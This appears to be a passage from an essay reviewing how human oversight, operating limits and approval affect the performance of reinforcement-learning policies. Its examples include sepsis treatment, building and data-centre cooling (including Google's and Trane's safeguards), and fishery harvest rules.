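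Other checks went less well. Among the 628 Californian patients set aside for testing, the policy's estimated advantage in reward was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. The results lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward the same weight. Two-hour steps blur the timing that the study was about, so the first of these results doesn't rule out a benefit, but a robust benefit should not depend much on the length of the step. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and doctors also started it, only 338 got it in the hour that the policy chose.

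The more basic problem is that doctors agreed or disagreed with the policy for their own reasons, not by assignment, and those reasons may have affected survival. Suppose vasopressin has no effect on survival. Of 1,000 patients, half are in attentive units, where 30% die, and half are in busier units, where 42% die. Treatment matches the policy for 70% of patients in the attentive units and 30% in the busier ones. Then 33.6% of the patients whose treatment matched the policy die, compared with 38.4% of the others, and the odds ratio for death is 0.81.

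Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that earlier vasopressin may partly reflect closer monitoring, and they adjusted for many recorded differences between patients. When they also adjusted for characteristics of hospitals and intensive-care units in one large group, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. They calculated an *E-value* of 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor linked to both agreement and survival by a ratio of about 1.5 could explain the whole association. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors removed it, for example by draining an abscess, and either could plausibly matter that much.

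*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of the field, similarly notes that these policies assume there are no unrecorded causes of this kind, "which is rarely true", and recommends treating most of their outputs as hypotheses. That seems right for OVISS. Its results justify a randomised trial, which Kalimouttou and colleagues say should come before bedside use, but they do not justify assuming that a doctor who departs from the rule is causing deaths.

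### Field tests in heating and cooling

Reinforcement learning is easier to test on buildings and factories than on patients, because a failed test usually only wastes some gas or leaves a room cold, but field results are still scarce. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for building control had applied it in a real building. It also warns that published savings are not comparable, because some studies measure energy and others measure cost, they use different baselines, and some report simulations while others report field results.

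A *simulation gap* is the difference between a policy's performance in a simulator and in the real system. The clearest recent case comes from the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a heating network there with a boiler, a heat store and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. A learned policy chose which machines to run every three minutes. It had trained in a detailed simulator whose gas and electricity totals came within 5–6% of measured values over two days. The researchers compared the policy with the factory's existing rules.

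| Measure | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation, 90 days: learned policy | Real plant, 3 days: rules | Real plant, 3 days: learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean running time of heat-and-power units (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
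| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward (higher is better) | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learned policy was 18% cheaper than the rules. On the real plant, it was about 4% more expensive and let the water fall much further below its target. It kept only a small advantage in emissions.

In simulation, the total reward rose even though the heat-and-power units ran for an average of 4.4 hours at a time instead of 15.6, which means more starts and more wear. The reward included a penalty for switching machines on, but other savings outweighed it. The policy also did not exploit changing electricity prices, one of the main opportunities. It kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never used the second heat-and-power unit. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing forecasts and to how they had weighted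 and discounted the reward.

The test lasted only three days, and the plant was in a different condition when each controller started, so one may have begun with more stored heat. This makes the total rewards from the real runs hard to compare. The cost per kilowatt-hour is a fairer measure, and a difference of 0.3 cents over three days could easily be chance. I would not conclude from it that the rules are better in general, but there is also no sign of the 18% saving.

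A policy that saves energy in the field can still look better than it is. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested two controllers for about a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. One, model predictive control, used a model of the house to plan the next 24 hours of heating and revised the plan every hour. The other, a reinforcement learning controller, planned in a similar way but kept adjusting its model and its priorities. It had learned from the house's own heating data without a simulator, so no simulation gap could arise.

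After adjusting for the weather, the learned controller used 20.9% less energy than a constant thermostat setting, and model predictive control used 18.1% less. But the learned controller kept the house colder. The indoor temperature averaged 18.3 °C, compared with 19.1 °C under model predictive control and 19.9 °C under the constant setting, while the occupants' preferred schedule averaged 19.5 °C. When Mulayim and colleagues also adjusted for indoor temperature, the savings fell to 8.0% for the learned controller and 11.3% for model predictive control, reversing their order. The difference between the two controllers was not statistically significant under either adjustment.

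The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learned controller. The first report came on the second day, and the controller then began to give comfort more weight. The two later reports came when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had asked for at that hour, so not every complaint was the controller's fault. The controller's main practical advantage was that its software would take less labour to set up. The researchers estimate about two days for another house, compared with five for model predictive control. Even one day of an engineer's time could cost more than $1,000, or several years of energy savings in a typical home.

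The best field result among these studies comes from a small office in Switzerland, which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues include in their review. *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy trained to open and close the valve of a cooling system built into the office ceiling. In simulation, the policy used 15–50% less energy than three sets of rules and strayed outside the comfortable temperature range 25% less. In the real office, during July and August 2023, it used about as much energy as the best of the three sets of rules but reduced temperature violations by 68%.

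So the energy saving disappeared, but comfort improved more than the simulation had suggested. The occupants still benefited, since they got a better-controlled office for the same energy. The evidence covers one room of 23 m² over one summer. Silvestri and colleagues also left out days on which the controller lost its connection for two and a half hours or more. Excluding those days is reasonable for judging the policy's decisions, but it leaves out failures that would affect a building owner.

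Some field tests include no comparison with another controller. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in a simulation of a family home in Madrid, then ran it in the real home in late March and early April. It mostly kept the rooms comfortable, although sunshine often overheated them. But the researchers compared its energy use with that of conventional control only in the simulator. They point out that underfloor heating responds so slowly that warmth left by one controller would affect the next one's results, and that switching between controllers might make the residents uncomfortable.

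A simulation gap can have ordinary causes, as their list of surprises shows. The house lacked two of the sensors the simulator assumed. Residents showered with the bathroom door open, which sent bursts of humidity into neighbouring rooms. The valve switches sat in a metal cabinet that weakened the Wi-Fi signal, so a valve could stay in the wrong position until the next decision half an hour later.

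The residents also intervened. Because the floor warmed slowly, they often turned up the heating, felt no change, and turned it up again. Manjavacas and colleagues say that these adjustments could waste heat and work against the policy, and that they made it hard to separate the policy's effects from the residents'. Oversight plausibly reduced performance here, but we can't tell by how much without a baseline or a record of what the policy would have achieved alone.

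### What people can lose by intervening

To measure how much performance is lost to human oversight, we need to know what the policy achieves in the field by itself. Often only a simulated result is available, and using it instead can overstate the loss. According to the simulation in Darmstadt, switching back to the rules would have lost 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Based on the three-day run, it would have saved 0.3 cents and kept the water hotter.

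If the occupants of the Indiana house had turned up the thermostat, the measured energy saving would have shrunk. But part of that saving came from keeping the house, on average, more than a degree colder than they wanted. Losing that part would have brought the result closer to what they had asked for, so it would be a mistake to treat the loss as a drawback of oversight.

An operator who overestimates a policy's efficacy will also override it too rarely. In the earlier example, where 2% of the policy's actions were wrong, random overrides did damage. If that 2% came from a simulator that missed some of the policy's mistakes, and the true figure is 10%, even random overrides help slightly.

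The opposite mistake is to treat an unproven gain as zero. The Swiss office did better under its learned policy, so switching back to the rules would have made it less comfortable. If the OVISS odds ratio reflects a true effect of earlier vasopressin, doctors who ignore the rule are giving up a far more important benefit. To measure how much performance is lost to oversight, researchers would have to compare the old rule, the policy alone and the policy with people able to override it, all in the field. Hospitals could hardly allow the policy to run alone for a drug like vasopressin. An office building could, but none of these energy studies tested all three conditions.

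## What operating limits and approval cost: cooling data centres and buildings

Google has cooled its data centres both with operator approval and with direct control by a learned system, so its experience comes close to a field comparison of the two. In 2016 a learned system recommended settings and operators applied them. By 2018 a newer system controlled the equipment itself, within limits the operators had set.

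### From recommendations to direct control at Google

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first system, which Google developed with its AI laboratory DeepMind. Engineers trained a group of neural networks on past sensor readings to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.2 means cooling and other overheads use 0.2 kWh for every kilowatt-hour the computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so the system could avoid recommending settings that would break a limit.

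Google tested the recommendations at one live data centre by turning them on and off. With them on, cooling used 40% less energy and the overhead part of PUE fell by 15%. Overhead fell by less because it also includes electrical losses and other waste unrelated to cooling.

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators learned some new practices from the AI's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

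The first cost of approval was labour. Google did not publish the hours involved, but a hypothetical example shows the rough scale. Suppose cooling draws 2 MW, the policy saves 12% of that, and electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. The saving is about $460 a day. If an operator approves a recommendation every five minutes and spends one minute on each, approval takes 4.8 hours a day, which costs $240 at $50 an hour. That is about half the saving, and at a plant half the size the labour would cost slightly more than the policy saves. If operators skip recommendations to save time, the plant loses some of the energy saving.

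Approving hourly recommendations would cost only $20 a day in labour. The energy lost by waiting would depend on how fast the best settings change. Luo and colleagues note that cooling demand is fairly stable in a Google data centre, so hourly approval might keep most of the energy saving there. It would probably lose more of the saving in a shopping centre, where demand changes with the number of visitors.

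### The eight safeguards

The 2018 system read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted how much energy different combinations of actions would use, and sent the best permitted combination to the plant. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for it. The table's last column is an assessment of when each safeguard could reduce the energy saving.

| Safeguard | What it does | When it can cost energy |
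|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Rules out actions that the system is not confident about | Whenever the best action is an unfamiliar one |
| Two-layer verification | Checks actions against limits in the cloud and again at the data centre | Whenever the best action lies outside a limit |
| Continuous monitoring | Detects broken limits | Only through the failovers it triggers |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant in a neutral state after a broken limit | Until AI control resumes |
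| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover | Briefly, during the handover |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud system and the plant in contact | Hardly ever |
| Backup rules | Run the plant when AI control is off | For as long as AI control is off |
| Human override | Lets operators leave AI control at any time | When the AI system would have done better |

Only the human override requires a person to act while the system is running. Operators do most of their oversight beforehand, when they write the limits. In normal operation, the first two safeguards account for nearly all of the lost performance, since the others matter mainly after something has gone wrong.

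Google deliberately kept the system within a narrower range than it could have used, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao describe the narrower range as a trade-off between risk and reward, but they do not estimate how much energy it wasted.

Even within that range, the reported saving grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to training data, which increased from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The seasons may also have contributed. Their graph starts in September 2017 and shows an average over the previous twelve months, but the system had been in control for less than a year, so the early figures cannot have covered a full winter of AI control. One operator praised how the system used winter conditions to produce colder water. *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data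 Center Cooling* (Electronics Cooling, 2018) pointed out that much of Google's data remained unpublished, so outsiders could not check these explanations.

### Why the 2016 and 2018 savings are not comparable

Google reported a saving of 40% when people carried out the actions and 30% when the system did so within narrow limits. These figures measure different things, so the ten-point gap is not evidence that the limits reduced the saving or that operators improved the results.

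The 2016 figure is the reduction in energy used for cooling at one data centre, compared with the same data centre when the recommendations were off. The 2018 figure is the reduction in energy per ton of cooling at several data centres, compared with their performance before AI control. (A ton is a rate of heat removal, about 3.5 kW.) Both percentages could describe the same plant if its cooling load fell. For example, if a plant goes from using 600 kW to provide 1,000 tons of cooling to using 360 kW to provide 857 tons, its total power falls by 40% and its energy per ton by 30%.

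The baselines may also differ if some of the data centres had already used the recommendation system. Their operators may have kept practices they learned from it, in which case the 30% saving would be in addition to part of the earlier saving. To find out how much approval reduced the savings, Google would have had to alternate between running the same plant with and without it, and measure both in the same way.

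### When a limit lowers performance and when it raises it

The cooling problem with limits is a *constrained optimisation* problem. The controller still looks for the policy with the highest expected return, but it must also satisfy two conditions, given here in a slightly simplified version of Luo and colleagues' notation:

$$x\le a_t\le y,\qquad c(s_t,\dots,s_{t+h})\le u$$

The first condition limits actions, for example by keeping the water set point between 5 and 9 °C. The second limits what happens afterwards. The function *c* might be the highest room temperature over the next *h* steps, and *u* the highest temperature people will accept.

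If the controller's model of the plant is correct, adding a limit cannot raise the best achievable return, because it only removes policies that were already available. The loss from the limit is the best return without it minus the best return with it, which is zero if the best policy would have stayed inside the limit anyway. In the Brisbane plant that Zhao and colleagues modelled, the best set point was below 7 °C under heavy load and above it under light load, so a maximum of 7 °C would reduce the return only under light load, and then only slightly.

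A limit can improve results when the model is wrong, because it can stop the controller from choosing an action that is best only in the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts that water at 11 °C would save 15% of energy and water at 8 °C would save 6%. The plant has never run at 11 °C, which would actually increase energy use by 5%, while 8 °C would save 5%. Without a limit, the controller chooses 11 °C and uses 5% more energy. With a maximum of 9 °C, it chooses 8 °C and saves 5%, an improvement of ten percentage points, even though the predicted saving is nine points lower.

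Such errors are common, because a controller that searches thousands of actions for the best prediction tends to find the ones whose value the model overestimates. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn that value estimates can be too high for actions unlike those in the training data. A limit helps only if it excludes the overestimated actions and leaves good ones available. In the example, banning only 8 °C would not help.

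A limit can also lower the return and still improve efficacy, if the reward leaves out something people care about. Zhan and colleagues compared several controllers on a small testbed with 22 real servers and one cooling unit, where the air in front of the servers was supposed to stay below 22 °C. Two aggressive learned controllers saved energy but did badly at staying below this temperature. A limit that stopped them from exceeding it would have raised their energy use, but a data centre operator would have preferred the result.

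### How the DeepMind and Trane controller handles limits

Luo and colleagues built their controller with Trane Technologies, a company that supplies building management systems. It uses an *ensemble* of ten neural networks, which have the same design but start from different random values and see the data in a different order. Each network predicts the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and 24 other quantities that have limits, such as water temperatures. Where the networks disagree, the controller treats the prediction as uncertain. Every five minutes it goes through these steps:

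1. It generates up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the limits on actions.
2. For each combination, it calculates the average of the ten predictions and their standard deviation, which measures how much the networks disagree.
3. It discards a combination if any predicted condition plus α standard deviations exceeds its limit. (For a lower limit, it subtracts them.)
4. It adds α standard deviations to the predicted energy use of each remaining combination and chooses the one with the lowest total.
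5. In 5% of decisions it explores instead. It picks at random among the remaining combinations, favouring those with low predicted energy use and high uncertainty.
6. The building management system checks the chosen settings and can change them before they reach the equipment.

The weight α determines how cautious the controller is, and Luo and colleagues set it to 1. The following invented example uses that weight and a temperature limit of 10 °C.

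| Action | Predicted energy (kWh) | Energy with penalty (kWh) | Predicted temperature (°C) | Temperature with margin (°C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 ± 2 | 102 | 8 ± 0.5 | 8.5 | Allowed |
| B | 90 ± 3 | 93 | 9 ± 0.5 | 9.5 | Chosen |
| C | 80 ± 4 | 84 | 9.5 ± 1 | 10.5 | Discarded |

C has the lowest predicted energy use, and its predicted temperature is within the limit. The controller discards C because adding the margin for uncertainty puts the temperature above 10 °C, and then chooses B over A. If the predictions are right, the margin wastes 10 kWh.

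Whether that is too much depends on how harmful it is to break the limit. If the errors followed a normal distribution with the standard deviations shown, C would exceed 10 °C about 31% of the time and B about 2%. Discarding C would be worthwhile if exceeding the limit once did more harm than wasting 35 kWh. It would for overheated servers, but perhaps not for a slightly warm corridor. The calculation also assumes that disagreement between the networks is a good measure of their error, although all ten can make the same mistake.

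With α = 0.5, C would just pass and the controller would choose it. C would also pass if more data halved the uncertainty about its temperature. But the controller explores only combinations that have passed the limits, so it will not try C to get that data. It has to learn about C from similar actions, and until C passes, it uses a combination it rates lower.

Luo and colleagues describe this algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. Other researchers are less sure that the Google system was reinforcement learning. Rawat counts the Trane experiments as field evidence but excludes Google's data centres until a public primary source shows they used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues, who also worked at Google, describe DeepMind's system as a predictive model of PUE.

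Rawat's caution is reasonable given how little Google published, but the classification matters more for counting successes of reinforcement learning than for understanding limits. Both controllers predict the results of many possible actions and take the best one the limits allow, so a limit affects them in the same way.

### Two live trials

The Trane experiments provide better evidence of savings than Google's before-and-after figures. One was at a university, where a single plant cooled several buildings, and the other was in a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each lasted about three months. The learned controller and Trane's existing rules ran on alternate days, so both operated in similar weather. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

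The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the existing rules at the first site and 13% less at the second. Engineers had tuned those rules before the trials, so the saving might be larger at an ordinary plant. The controller saved most in cool weather and at low demand. When demand was high, the machines were running near full capacity, so the controller had fewer choices.

The controller achieved these savings under 59 limits on actions and 24 on conditions. The existing rules ran the plant by default, and the learned controller could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. The plant automatically returned to the rules if the controller broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action. Trane and the researchers could also switch the controller off whenever its recommendations worried them. After a manual stop, someone at Trane had to flip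 the switch again. If the stop came at 11 pm and nobody was available until 8 am, the plant would lose nine hours of savings.

So the controller achieved a worthwhile saving under extensive oversight. The trials did not measure how much the oversight reduced the saving, because the controller never ran without limits.

Some design choices made the system easier for facility managers to understand or specify. Luo and colleagues replaced discounting with a fixed look-ahead period. They also used limits rather than penalties in the reward, because they found it very hard to get people to say how many kilowatt-hours a breach was worth.

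The fixed look-ahead period can reduce performance if it is too short. In the earlier example, a warmer set point saves 2 kWh immediately but uses an extra 5 kWh over the following hour. A controller looking 15 minutes ahead would count the whole saving but less than 1 kWh of the extra use. Luo and colleagues could use such a short period partly because hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run, a choice whose effects last two hours or more. Rawat finds that other field deployments also generally confine learning to one component of a larger system.

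### Limits that were wrong

Facility managers had never had to write down their requirements so precisely, and some of the limits they agreed with the researchers turned out to be wrong. One limit on a water temperature depended on six other measurements and settings. Limits could also conflict. For instance, one might require two pumps to run whenever a chiller is on, while another caps the flow below what two pumps produce at their lowest speed.

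Luo and colleagues found mistakes in the operating limits in two ways. Sometimes the learned controller had no permitted action left, which they traced to contradictory limits. At other times the existing rule-based controller took an action that the limits prohibited for the learned controller, which would have taken the same action if allowed. They worked with Trane to relax these limits.

In both cases the limits reduced performance without making anyone safer. The second check is easy enough to do before a policy runs, since engineers can search the old controller's records for actions that the new limits would prohibit. Not every such action means a limit is bad, because the old controller may have made mistakes, but each is worth discussing with the facility manager.

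How much a limit reduces efficiency also depends on which measurement it applies to. At one site, the water leaving the plant could be at most 45 °F (7.2 °C), but a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the main pipe, so water from a chiller set to 45 °F measured 43 °F in the pipe. The learned controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which still met the limit in the main pipe. If the managers had applied the 45 °F limit to the chiller's set point, the plant would have kept making its water colder than necessary. But the higher setting was useful only if the sensor in the main pipe was accurate. If that sensor read too low, the controller had learned to exceed the real limit without anyone noticing.

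### Limits and learning

A controller learns little from a plant that always runs the same way, so narrow operating limits can also reduce future savings. Lazic and colleagues tested this in a large data centre, where their controller set fan speeds and water valves on the server floor. They let it vary these settings at random for three hours, within a range that past data suggested was safe and with a cap on how fast each setting could change. They then compared the model trained on those three hours with one trained on a week of records from the existing controllers, which was 56 times as much data.

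Each model then ran the cooling for about a day. Under similar conditions, fans and water cost 110 units with the model trained on three hours of random trials and 118 with the one trained on a week of routine records. They cost 140 with a third model, trained on three hours of data from a controller that always took the action it estimated to be best. The difference between the first two is weak evidence after one day each, and it almost disappears without the adjustment for conditions. Even so, three hours of varied data were at least as useful as a week of routine operation, and the researchers collected them without leaving the safe range.

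Luo and colleagues had a similar experience. Their model failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use until they discarded the old controller's records, which made up most of their data, and trained only on data collected under the learned controller. A limit that lets a setting vary may therefore reduce performance only slightly in the long run, while one that fixes the setting at a single value prevents the controller from learning whether another would be better.

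### Widening the limits in stages

Zhan and colleagues' work at a commercial data centre in China gives the best available indication of how much a cautious start reduces performance. In 2024, their learned policy controlled cooling units in two server rooms for more than 2,000 hours. The operator first let it control only four of the 11 units in a room, then six, and eventually all of them.

With four units under its control, the policy reduced cooling energy relative to server energy by 15–18% in one room and 14% in the other. With six units, the reduction was 16% in both rooms, and with all units, it was 21% and 20%. So the initial restriction made the reduction about three to six percentage points smaller while the operator found out whether the policy was safe. These figures compare runs in May with runs between September and November, when conditions may have differed. But efficiency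 also rose with the number of units in shorter tests, which the researchers ran over similar hours of the day. Zhan and colleagues observed no violations of the safety limits.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy, trained in a simulator, that has controlled airflow, and no other setting, in one pilot region since 2021. The permitted ranges of temperature and humidity stayed fixed. The policy reduced the fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and Meta was extending it to other existing sites. Because fan power rises with about the cube of the airflow, a 20% energy saving requires only about 7% less air. A policy that controls only airflow can therefore save a lot of fan energy through small changes, though fans account for only part of the energy used for cooling.

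These cases are still exceptional. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for a hotel's cooling valves that has not yet taken control of them. Fixed rules limit its actions, and no learned component can relax them. For example, a valve can move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so it needs at least 40 minutes to go from 20% to fully open. This protects the equipment but could leave a room warm after a sudden rise in demand. The rule also interfered with training. The usual method of adjusting how much a policy varies its actions targeted a level of variation that the rule made impossible, so the researchers had to replace it with a fixed schedule.

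The controller runs in *shadow mode* on 104 units, recording what it would do while the existing system operates the valves. Shadow mode is the strictest possible limit, and the hotel forgoes any saving from the controller while it lasts. Ali and colleagues replayed sixty days of data and concluded that the controller was fit to take over. But they say that only a trial in which it operates the valves can establish whether it outperforms the existing system.

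## Reviewing a policy before it is used: fisheries and conservation

People who set fishing quotas or plan nature reserves have plenty of time to review a policy, but judging it is hard. Nobody can run a fishery for 50 years to test a policy, so researchers train it on a model of the fish population, and biologists may dispute that model. If the policy is a neural network, reviewers also can't see why it makes a given decision.

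### A quota based on the wrong growth rate

Many fishery models assume *logistic growth*:

$$N_{t+1}=N_t+rN_t\left(1-\frac{N_t}{K}\right)-h_t$$

Here *N*ₜ is the stock in year *t*, *h*ₜ is the catch, *r* is the growth rate when fish are scarce, and *K* is the capacity, the largest stock the water can support. A small stock produces few young, and a stock near capacity runs short of food and space. Growth is fastest at half of capacity, where it is *rK*/4 a year, the largest catch the stock can keep replacing.

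Suppose the capacity is 1,000 tonnes and the stock is now 500. The largest sustainable catch is 100 tonnes a year if the growth rate is 0.4, and 75 tonnes if it is 0.3. A policy trained on a model with a rate of 0.4 recommends a fixed quota of 100 tonnes, and a cautious reviewer caps it at 70.

The cap reduces the catch by 30 tonnes a year if the model is right, but it prevents a collapse if the true rate is 0.3. In that case, without the cap, the stock would fall to 475 tonnes after one year, 369 after five and 182 after ten, and the fleet would catch the last fish in the thirteenth year. The decline would be hard to notice at first, because the stock would shrink by only 5% in the first year and a survey can easily be 10% wrong.

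The cap is safe only if the growth rate is at least 0.28. At 0.25, even 70 tonnes a year would eventually empty the fishery. The cap may also reduce the total catch by less than it seems to, because uncaught fish stay in the water and breed. If the rate is 0.4, the fleet catches 150 tonnes less over five years under the cap, but the stock grows to about 640 tonnes. The agency could then lift the cap and let the fleet catch the extra 140 tonnes. A temporary cap therefore mostly postpones the catch, though a fisher with a loan to repay may not be able to wait.

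All of this assumes a fixed quota. A policy that responds to stock surveys could reduce the catch as the stock fell. *Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) describes two classic rules that do this. *Constant mortality* takes the same share of the stock every year, and *constant escapement* leaves the same amount in the water and takes the rest. The table applies them to this fishery, starting from 500 tonnes and assuming accurate surveys.

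| Rule | If the true growth rate is 0.4 | If the true growth rate is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota of 100 tonnes | Catch stays at 100, stock at 500 | Stock gone in year 13 |
| Fixed quota of 70 tonnes | Catch stays at 70, stock rises to 774 | Catch stays at 70, stock rises to 629 |
| Take 20% of the stock | Catch stays at 100, stock at 500 | Catch falls to 67, stock to 333 |
| Leave 500 tonnes, take the rest | Catch stays at 100, stock at 500 | Catch is 75, stock stays at 500 |

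The last rule achieves the best sustainable catch in both cases even if nobody knows the growth rate, because a logistic stock always grows fastest at half of capacity. But it closes the fishery completely whenever the stock is below the threshold. The policy's response to surveys that come in lower than the model predicted therefore matters more to a reviewer than whether the model's growth rate is exactly right.

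### Adaptive management

Environmental agencies already have a method for acting while they are unsure which model is right. It is called *adaptive management*, a term from the 1970s, and it means learning about a system while managing it. Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain the formal version in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*. Managers start with several models and a probability for each. They choose the action with the best expected result, observe the outcome, and use Bayes' rule to give more weight to the models that predicted it well.

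In the fishery example, managers might consider growth rates of 0.3 and 0.4 equally likely and set the quota at 70 tonnes. After a year, the two models predict stocks of 505 and 530 tonnes. If a survey with a typical error of 10% finds 510 tonnes, the probability of the lower growth rate rises only from 50% to 53%. After five years, the models predict 525 and 640 tonnes, and a survey finding 530 would by itself raise that probability from 50% to 84%.

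The United States Fish and Wildlife Service has regulated duck hunting in this way since 1995. Its managers have considerably changed the weights they give their models, but climate change now causes problems because the population models don't include it.

Adaptive management and reinforcement learning both describe a problem in terms of states, actions, rewards and a policy that selects an action for each state. In adaptive management, managers learn which model is right and then use it to calculate the best action. *Model-free* reinforcement learning instead learns directly which actions earn high rewards, without estimating a population's growth rate.

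Learning a policy helps with large problems, where the calculations in adaptive management soon take too long. On the Tallapoosa River in the United States, managers had to balance wildlife, recreation and revenue from a dam. They reduced everything they monitored to three possible states of the river and considered only four ways of releasing water. A learned policy could handle far more states and ways of releasing water.

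But reinforcement learning also needs far more experience than real management provides. Duck managers have made about 30 annual decisions since 1995, while one of the fishery policies described below trained on six million simulated years. A policy therefore has to be trained in a simulator, built on someone's model, before it is used.

If the developers then freeze the policy, it will respond to new surveys but will never learn from them that its simulator had the wrong growth rate. If they let it keep learning, the policy that sets the quota ten years later will differ from the one reviewers approved, and Chapman, Xu and colleagues ask how anyone could meaningfully oversee such a policy. With yearly decisions, an agency could freeze the policy, correct the simulator every few years, retrain and review again. Reinforcement learning would then be a tool within adaptive management rather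 than a replacement for it.

An agency could learn faster by experimenting, for instance by allowing a catch of 150 tonnes for a few years to see how the stock responds. Managers generally avoid such experiments when the stakes are high. In all three of the paper's environmental cases (the river, the ducks, and horseshoe crabs in Delaware Bay), managers planned to learn only from decisions made for other reasons.

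### Learned harvest policies and simple rules

Montealegre-Mora and colleagues compared learned policies with the two classic rules in four simulated fisheries. They ran each policy 100 times for up to 200 years, and a run ended early with a penalty if any species nearly died out. With a single species, the learned policy reproduced constant escapement. When the fleet caught one of three species, every approach did about equally well. The learned policy performed best when the fleet caught two competing species that shared a predator, and it still performed best when one species' growth rate halved over a century.

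In that last fishery, the best-scoring version of constant mortality often brought a species close to extinction. Taking a smaller share was safer but reduced profit, by around 15% for the more cautious versions. The learned policy avoided most of the near-extinctions and still scored higher, because it cut fishing when the predator became scarce. So a reviewer who wants more caution could give up much less profit by asking for a policy that adjusts fishing to the predator's numbers than by asking for a smaller share every year.

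The policy was a neural network with only three inputs, so the researchers could plot it. It resembled constant escapement with thresholds that varied with the other species. Plotting also showed that, in the single-species fishery, the network recommended heavy fishing at some very low stocks, where it should have recommended none. The researchers think it learned this early in training, when extinction often looked certain and catching the last fish scored better than leaving them. Later it hardly ever encountered such low stocks, so training never corrected the error. The error would not show up in average scores because such low stocks are so rare, but a rule against fishing below a minimum stock would remove it with almost no downside.

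The simulations assumed that managers count every species exactly and that the fleet catches exactly what the managers allow. The researchers also tested whether their result depended on the model's parameters, but they retrained the policy each time they changed them. This test shows that the method works on many model fisheries. A reviewer most needs to know how a policy trained on one model fishery would perform if the real fishery resembled another, and the researchers did not test this.

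A second simulation study, *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024), included survey errors of about 10%. It modelled walleye, a freshwater fish that managers in Alberta protect with catch limits on about 30 lakes. Walleye occasionally produce far more young than usual, so the model gave each year a 2.5% chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number. The researchers optimised policies for three goals and ran each policy through 500 simulations of 1,000 years.

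The simple rules were a constant fishing rate and the *precautionary rule* that Canada's government recommends. The precautionary rule allows no fishing below one stock level and a fixed rate above a higher one, and the rate rises gradually between the two. Scores in the table are comparable only within a column.

| Policy | Largest total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish (older than ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
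| Constant rate | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Precautionary rule, default settings | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule, optimised settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Learned from stock size | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Learned from stock size and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For the first two goals, a simple rule with well-chosen settings did as well as a neural network. In this model, the optimised precautionary rule caught 11% more than the default and is just as easy to read. The researchers treat nearly all the policies as equal on total catch because their averages lie within one standard deviation of each other. But that deviation mostly reflects luck with bumper years, and 500 runs give averages accurate to within about one point, so the 11% gain is too large to be chance.

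For trophy fish, the network that also received the fish's average weight as an input scored about 30% higher than any other policy. It stopped fishing after a year that produced unusually many young fish, waited roughly 8 to 15 years for them to grow, and then caught up to three quarters of them over a short period. A committee might well reject this plan in favor of a steady rate of fishing, which would lower the score by about a quarter. That choice could still be right, because the reward gave no credit for letting people fish every year.

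This gain may not have required a neural network. None of the simple rules used the fish's weight, and the network given only stock size did no better than a constant rate. Nobody tested a written rule such as "after a bumper year, wait until the average fish is large". The optimised precautionary rule also scored below the constant rate, even though the constant rate is almost a special case of it, so the search evidently missed better settings.

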